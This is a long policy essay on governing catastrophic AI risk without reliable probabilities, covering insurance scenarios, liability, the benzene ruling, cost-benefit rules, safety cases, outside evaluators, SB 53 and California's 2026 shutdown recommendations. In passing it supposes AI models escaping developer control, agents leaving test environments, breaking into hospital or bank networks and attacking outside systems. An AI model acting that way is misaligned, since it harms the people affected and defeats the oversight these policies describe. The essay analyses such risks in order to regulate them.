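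Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud-computing provider for up to a week. The office specifies the coordinates of the crash and the types of buildings it damages. Insurers estimate what they would owe for damaged property, lost business and injured workers, and how much of this the government would have to pay. A contractor then combines the answers and removes the companies' names. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of the insurers required to respond do so. The whole program costs the government $4–7 million a year.

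An AI scenario for insurers might describe a model that helps criminals shut down several hospital networks, or one that escapes its developer's control and disrupts payments. Insurers already estimate losses from cyberattacks and epidemics, so they could reuse much of that work. Writing the scenario might also draw officials' attention to inexpensive defenses, and it would add a danger to insurers' lists that they might otherwise miss, as they missed terrorism before 2001.

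The exercise would not show how likely an attack is, because insurers are told that it has happened and asked only to estimate the losses. One modeled attack on nuclear plants produced losses above $240 billion. If such an attack had a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $240 million a year, but at 1 in a million it would be $240,000. The insurers' estimates are equally consistent with either probability. The estimates also leave out uninsured losses, which can be larger than insured ones. The September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion in total damage, and insurance covered less than half of it.

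Carpenter and colleagues expect that underwriting, or assessing and pricing risks, would reduce attention to the least plausible disasters. An exercise that asked only about costs could not do that. An earlier theoretical paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), proposed a more ambitious version in which one group invents scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimates their losses and probabilities. The separation should stop people from rating a disaster as likely because they had just imagined it vividly. Underwriters would have no better evidence than other forecasters, but they might answer more carefully if they had to sell insurance at the prices they named.

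Carpenter concedes in the August essay that AI disasters could be much larger than a terrorist attack, and that one might set off others. Insurers would then have to estimate the loss from a chain of events, which is harder than pricing damage around a known crash site. An experiment at this cost would still be worthwhile for the loss estimates alone.

### What a court would have to decide

Companies have little reason to buy liability insurance unless someone can sue them. In comments for LawAI in April 2025, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold warned California's working group on frontier AI that insurance probably would not work without liability. California's SB 53 adds little liability, since it caps penalties at $1 million. Most claims for damage would therefore rest on older law, especially negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

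The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. A company owes a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss

When a precaution makes the loss less likely but not impossible, the relevant probability is the part it removes. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and might prevent a $1 billion loss:

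$20 million / $1 billion = 0.02

The developer has a duty to adopt the safeguard only if it lowers the yearly chance of the loss by more than 2 percentage points. A regulator calculates a break-even probability in the same way, but a court does the calculation after the accident.

Now suppose the loss has happened and each side calls an expert:

| | Victims' expert | Developer's expert |
|---|---|---|
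| Yearly chance without the safeguard | 5% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance with the safeguard | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance averted | 4% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss averted | $40 million | $4 million |
| Did the developer owe the safeguard? | Yes | No |

The experts agree that the safeguard removes 80% of the risk, and a good test might confirm that. They disagree about how large the risk was without the safeguard, which the test would not show. The accident is some evidence for the higher figure, but the legal question is what the developer should have known beforehand. A jury that has just heard about the damage may find the accident hard to ignore when deciding that.

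Trout explains that, in practice, courts mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. They can do this without estimating a probability, but a developer may escape liability if its competitors are equally careless. This approach also gives insurers a reason to bring the worst companies up to the usual standard without raising it, since a higher standard would expose all their customers to more claims.

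### Paying for a disaster in advance

Legislators could avoid the Hand formula by adopting strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law already treats some dangerous activities this way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which sets out Weil's position, compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. The developer, rather than the court, would have to judge whether a safeguard was worth its cost, knowing that it would pay for any accident.

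Liability works only for harm a developer can pay for. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. Further deaths would cost the company nothing, so it would have no financial reason to prevent them. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. The award would reflect the uninsurable risk the developer had taken.

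Imagine a developer worth $100 billion whose model has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer could pay only a hundredth of the damage, so it expects to pay just $10 million. The other $990 million falls on everyone else. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $50 million accident. In a simple version of Weil's proposal, the punitive damages for that accident would be:

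$990 million / 0.1 = $9.9 billion

The developer can afford this, and would now expect to bear the full cost of the risk while there was still time to reduce it.

This award is hard to set because it depends on the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. If the developer's expert estimated that probability at 1 in 100,000, the award would fall to $990 million. The court would also need the probability of the smaller accident, since halving that probability would double the award. The court needs neither figure to set compensation for the accident itself.

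American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be lawful, and a $9.9 billion award on top of $50 million in compensation would be 198 times. Judges have also generally reserved punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which would exclude many accidents. And a model's first serious failure may be the catastrophe itself, in which case courts would have had no earlier accident to act on.

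Large punitive awards would also make liability harder to insure, because an insurer can plan for a $50 million claim much more easily than for one that might bring a further $9.9 billion in punitive damages. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning such awards would make liability easier to insure, but that scholars disagree about which policy would be better for society. Weil's supporters could answer that an insurer's refusal to cover such an award is important information about the developer.

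The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects to broad strict liability more generally. In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reproduced on LexBlog, Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health or other insurance. Making companies insure the same injuries would raise prices, and customers might pay more for the extra cover than the added safety is worth. This objection is strongest for common injuries and weaker for a catastrophe so large that the victims' own insurers could not pay either.

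Even well-designed liability would leave some safety work undone. A supporter of AI liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concedes that liability does not solve the problem of research that benefits everyone. A developer that discovers a better way to control AI models and publishes it pays for all the research, but its competitors also benefit. Liability for its own accidents gives the developer a reason to use the method, but not to help others use it.

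## What can the law require without a reliable number?

Lawsuits come after accidents, so legislators who want to prevent accidents must impose duties on AI developers even though nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. American law allows for this uncertainty. Neither the Supreme Court nor the federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis requires a safety agency to give an exact probability, though both expect some evidence in its place.

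### The benzene decision

The leading case concerns benzene, a chemical that manufacturers use in motor fuels, solvents and pesticides. By the 1970s, studies had shown that workers who breathed large amounts of it were more likely to develop leukemia. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA was following its general policy on substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukemia.

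The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, so before OSHA could issue a standard, it had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. He added that this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

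OSHA might have met this test with the industry's own figures. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers:

2 / (30,000 × 6) = 1 in 90,000 per worker per year

Over a 45-year career, that is 1 in 2,000, half the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. OSHA rejected the estimate, saying that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely and that it had to choose the most protective limit. In 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a numerical risk assessment.

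The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Four justices supported requiring a significant risk, and only three of them joined the passages on how OSHA must prove one. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit for a different reason, because he thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance. A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing". A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court settled a question the benzene case had left open, ruling that the same act did not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits.

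The benzene decision interprets one statute, so it would not bind an AI regulator directly. But if Congress authorized "reasonably necessary" safety standards for AI, companies would probably ask the courts to read the same requirement into the new law. The regulator could respond with laboratory trials, incident reports and experts' estimates. Stevens allowed an agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and to keep monitoring workers exposed below the limit in case it had set the limit too high. But an AI regulator could not rely only on the fact that nobody had proved a model safe.

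The "more likely than not" test suits catastrophes poorly. Suppose a regulator considers any yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 significant. Its specialists think there is a 40% chance that a model's true risk is 1 in 100 and a 60% chance that it is 1 in a million:

average risk = 0.4 × 1/100 + 0.6 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 250

The average is 40 times the regulator's limit. But the true risk is more likely than not to be below the limit, so the regulator would fail the test. Congress could prevent this by choosing a different standard of proof or by making companies prove that their models are safe. Stevens noted that Congress had shifted the burden of proof to companies for some toxic substances. OSHA lost because it had done so without Congress's permission.

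### Cost-benefit analysis without probabilities

Federal agencies must also justify their major rules to the White House, following guidance called Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote the 2003 version in November 2023. President Trump's January 2025 order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directed the budget office to bring back the 2003 version. The order's "ten-for-one" rule requires an agency that wants a new regulation to identify ten others to eliminate.

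The 2003 guidance lets an agency present several scenarios without probabilities if the science is too uncertain to estimate them, but the agency should include any evidence about which scenario is most likely. If the uncertainty could change the conclusion, the agency should consider doing more research before it issues the rule. An AI regulator could therefore include an AI-assisted epidemic in its official analysis without giving a probability. But a company that opposed the rule could use the same guidance to demand years of further research while models continued to improve.

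In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, law professor Farber (2022) complains that the guidance does not explain how to write the scenarios or what to do with them afterward. Farber gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood may be impossible to quantify. Agencies that care about rigor may give such dangers little attention in their analysis, even though the dangers could matter more than everything else in it.

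An agency can make a scenario more useful by adding a break-even probability, as in the earlier example of safeguards against an epidemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists break-even analysis among the tools in its draft guide to uncertainty.

Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, not to Congress or state legislatures. California could therefore impose duties on AI developers without any such analysis.

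### The case for precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle think governments should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, is one of its best-known critics. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that acting and not acting both carry risks, so a strict version of the principle would forbid both.

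Sunstein has nevertheless defended weaker versions of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. As Farber summarizes them, the mildest requires regulators only to take very unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger one adds a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. The strongest requires regulators to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

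The strongest version resembles the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road, because they might be killed. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general but sees a case for it when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes and the worst would be catastrophic. Even then, he hesitates if avoiding the worst case would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. That is a serious obstacle to using the rule for AI, since supporters of AI expect such gains.

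Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, relied on cost-benefit analysis instead. His book *Catastrophe* (2004) discusses several possible disasters, including superintelligent machines and a particle accelerator in New York that might conceivably have created a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered a low figure, and assumed a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of the accident:

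$600 trillion / 10 million = $60 million a year

The probability was little more than a guess, but the calculation showed that even a tiny chance of extinction could be a substantial cost for a single research project.

Posner also suggested working backward from what a government already spends. If it spends $100 million a year to remove a danger that would cost $10 trillion, it is acting as though the yearly probability is at least 1 in 100,000. Officials who believe the danger is much more likely than that have a reason to spend more. The calculation shows whether their budget matches their stated beliefs, but not what the true probability is.

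### Weighing the best and worst cases

Farber considers maximin too blunt when precaution is expensive, and prefers a rule that also counts the best outcome. Economists call it α-maxmin:

score = α × value of worst outcome + (1 − α) × value of best outcome

The number α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. Here is how the rule might apply to a new AI model, with invented values in billions of dollars:

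| Decision | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Score if α = 0.02 | Score if α = 0.25 | Score if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let anyone download the model | 100 | −1,000 | 78 | −175 | −725 |
| Sell access to vetted customers | 60 | −100 | 56.8 | 20 | −60 |
| Do not release it | 0 | −20 | −0.4 | −5 | −15 |

Maximin would keep the model off the market, because the worst outcome of that option, −20, is the least bad of the three. Under Farber's preferred rule, open release scores highest if α is below about 0.04, vetted access if α is between 0.04 and 0.43, and no release if α is above that.

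Officials need to answer only three questions to use this rule: what the best plausible outcome is, what the worst one is, and how pessimistic to be. Farber likes that elected officials and the public can understand these questions, so experts cannot hide a value judgment in technical analysis. Officials don't have to estimate a probability, but they do have to express their pessimism as a number, α, which works in the formula exactly as a probability of the worst outcome would. An official who sets α at 0.25 makes the same choice as someone who believes the worst outcome has a one-in-four chance of happening.

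Farber also recommends robust decision making, a method from the research organization RAND. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds to hundreds of thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then redesign it and repeat. An AI regulator could do this with existing models of cybercrime, varying the number of attackers, their chance of success and the strength of defenses. If checking customers' identities kept losses low in nearly every future, the regulator could require the checks without deciding which future was most likely. Someone would still have to decide which futures were plausible enough to include and how large a loss counted as failure.

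### Precaution has risks too

A rule that delays AI models can lead to deaths, for example if researchers develop a vaccine later or hospitals face attackers without the best defensive tools. Careful developers might also fall behind careless ones, the reason Anthropic gave for no longer promising to pause on its own. Sunstein adds that new technology may offer "miracles", unlikely but enormous benefits that mirror the worst cases. *Regulation in an Uncertain World*, a 2012 White House speech on regulatory policy, listed "here's the worst case" among the slogans that careful measurement should replace. It compared people who use such slogans to baseball scouts who judge players by their build.

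These costs can change which option maximin selects. Suppose that in the table above, withholding the model might leave a country without a defense against an attack costing $2 trillion. The worst outcome of "do not release it" would then be −2,000, and maximin would select vetted access instead. Anyone can change the result this way by imagining a worse disaster under the option that maximin currently selects.

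Defenders of precaution can reply that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A government that delays a model by six months can still allow it afterward, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo an epidemic. This is a good argument for short delays and for special care with open release. It is weaker for long delays, because the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment are also irreversible. The case for precaution is strongest for measures that sacrifice few benefits, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or requiring companies to disclose what they know about their models.

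### What published frameworks and incident reports reveal

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. According to the National Law Review, a developer that releases a new or substantially changed frontier model must publish a report listing the model's release date, types of output and intended uses, along with a way to contact the company. Large developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they apply industry standards and use outside evaluators.

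A published framework lets customers, journalists and officials compare a company's promises with its behavior. Employees may know when the company breaks its own rules, and the law protects those who speak up (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But a framework does not show whether the promises are strict enough. SB 53 sets no particular standard for the contents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so each company decides how much risk to accept. One developer could promise to stop work when a model can help a novice make a weapon, another could promise only to hold a meeting, and both could comply.

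Critics made this point soon after the law passed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also considers transparency insufficient and opposes using SB 53 as the national standard. Disclosure can still be useful, because regulators can verify a company's promises only if they are written down.

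The law can require developers to report what has already gone wrong. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to warn the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the bill before it passed. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for all safety incidents. Its fines would also have been higher, at up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first offense and 30% for later ones, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. A first fine for a model that cost $500 million in computing could have reached $50 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

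Officials can count incidents without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but they still have to interpret the count. Suppose one company reports ten cases in which an AI agent left its test environment and did no damage, and another reports a single case in which an agent reached a hospital's network. To decide which company needs stricter supervision, officials have to judge how close each incident came to a disaster and how much danger is acceptable.

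### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It goes further than disclosure because the company has to persuade someone. British regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, and extended them to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that people can check. For an AI model, the main claim might be that selling access to vetted customers will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could support it like this:

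1. Laboratory trials show that the model gives novices little practical help.
2. Where it could help, filters block dangerous requests, and professional attackers failed to get around them.
3. Criminals cannot easily pass the identity checks.
4. Thieves are unlikely to steal the model and run it without the filters.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. If new tests show that the model helps novices, the first claim fails, and the developer has to rely more on the other three. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), expect this to happen as AI improves. They distinguish four arguments a developer might make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. Today's tests are best suited to the inability argument, which is also the first that more capable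 models will invalidate.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model like the biology model that two lawyers disagreed about would probably stay off the market. After the benzene decision, a federal agency would need clear authority from Congress to require a safety case.

A safety case reveals how a company reasons and where its evidence is thin. The judgment about acceptable risk returns in the words "safe enough". Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of five independent claims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold:

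0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The reviewer should then be only 59% confident in the whole argument. Someone must decide whether that is enough, and the decision should depend on how bad the consequences would be if the argument were wrong.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with a long service record was already safe. AI developers are similarly tempted to assume that their model is safe, since they write the case after spending large sums on a model they hope to sell.

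### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check whether a company's claims are true. An evaluator might confirm that a developer tested its model on 1,000 dangerous requests and that the model answered two of them. But the evaluator cannot say whether two is too many unless somebody has set a limit.

Two leading companies gave evaluators more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks, and it can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own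 findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators with this kind of access can examine internal evidence that a test of a public chatbot would miss. They may also notice when a company's published account differs from what its staff know. But unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and have legal powers, these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they assess. Their assessments can also be heavily redacted, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic was.

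Government evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same administration wants to promote an AI company and judge its models, outsiders may doubt a favorable result.

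California has passed two laws to build up the AI auditing profession. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. These laws can make auditors more honest and their audits easier to compare, but they will do less to limit catastrophic risk unless the state also decides what a model must achieve to pass.

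### SB 53 after a year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to carrying out SB 53, by Ziosi and 12 co-authors led by Scott Singer. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 compromises by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended this "trust but verify" approach before the law passed.

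The guide shows that more than a year after the law passed, California still had to make basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first. Ziosi and the co-authors also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two are the "verify" half of the policy, so California has begun trusting companies before putting in place most of the means to check them. The guide does not measure how well companies have complied or whether the law has made anyone safer.

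The group knows the subject well but is not entirely disinterested. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the expert group behind the 2025 report, has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works at the state emergency office that receives the incident reports, and a third, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce.

Other states acted before there were results. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside California's law. As with the casualty figures, agreement among the states is weak evidence that the policy works. Better information may come from the emergency office's first anonymous summary of incidents, which it must publish in 2027, and from the Department of Technology's first recommendations on which models and developers to cover, which are due by January 1, according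 to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### California's November recommendations

By September 2026, Governor Newsom no longer thought disclosure was enough. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that after AI agents attacked outside computer systems, he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier proposed a national registry and licensed private evaluators.

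The state released the result on November 18. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes it, the plan would replace much of the trust in SB 53 with compulsory checks:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write safety protocols before training | Developers publish their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards for all AI companies |
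| Outside checks | Annual independent audits | Developers explain how they use outside evaluators | Independent testing during training, development and release |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty | Companies need verified shutdown plans, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that designs its own successor | No specific limit | No specific limit | The state can cap its development and use |

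Minimum standards would move the judgment about acceptable risk from companies to the state, where voters have some influence over it. They would not make the judgment easier, since whoever writes them will have to set a maximum probability of harm and a pass mark for the tests, which the announcement omits. The plan would also apply the standards to every AI company. Giving a small maker of scheduling software the same duties as the developer of a frontier model would burden harmless products, as Guha and colleagues warned.

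The shutdown power depends less on a forecast. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that it would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Officials could point to an event that had already happened, such as an agent breaking into a bank, and to the company's refusal to stop it. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, they might instead have to prove that 50 people were about to die. But some disasters give no such warning. A model could help a terrorist design a weapon without ever appearing to malfunction. A shutdown order also cannot stop copies that people have already downloaded.

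A cap on AI that improves itself would be harder to apply. The state describes the danger as a model designing its successor "without human input". Under a literal reading, a company could avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each design, even if AI did all the research. A limit on the pace of progress would be harder to evade this way, but evaluators would need a more precise measure than METR had in its assessment of Anthropic.

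The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a similar list on the same day. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British regulation, among them independent verification, safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. The first gap is that the harms and acceptable risks are not defined. That is a sensible place to begin, because verifiers need to know what to verify and officials need to know when to stop a system.

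California's recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has also asked Congress to adopt the plan, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress instead passed a bill that overrode state laws, California's standards might disappear before anyone had tested them.
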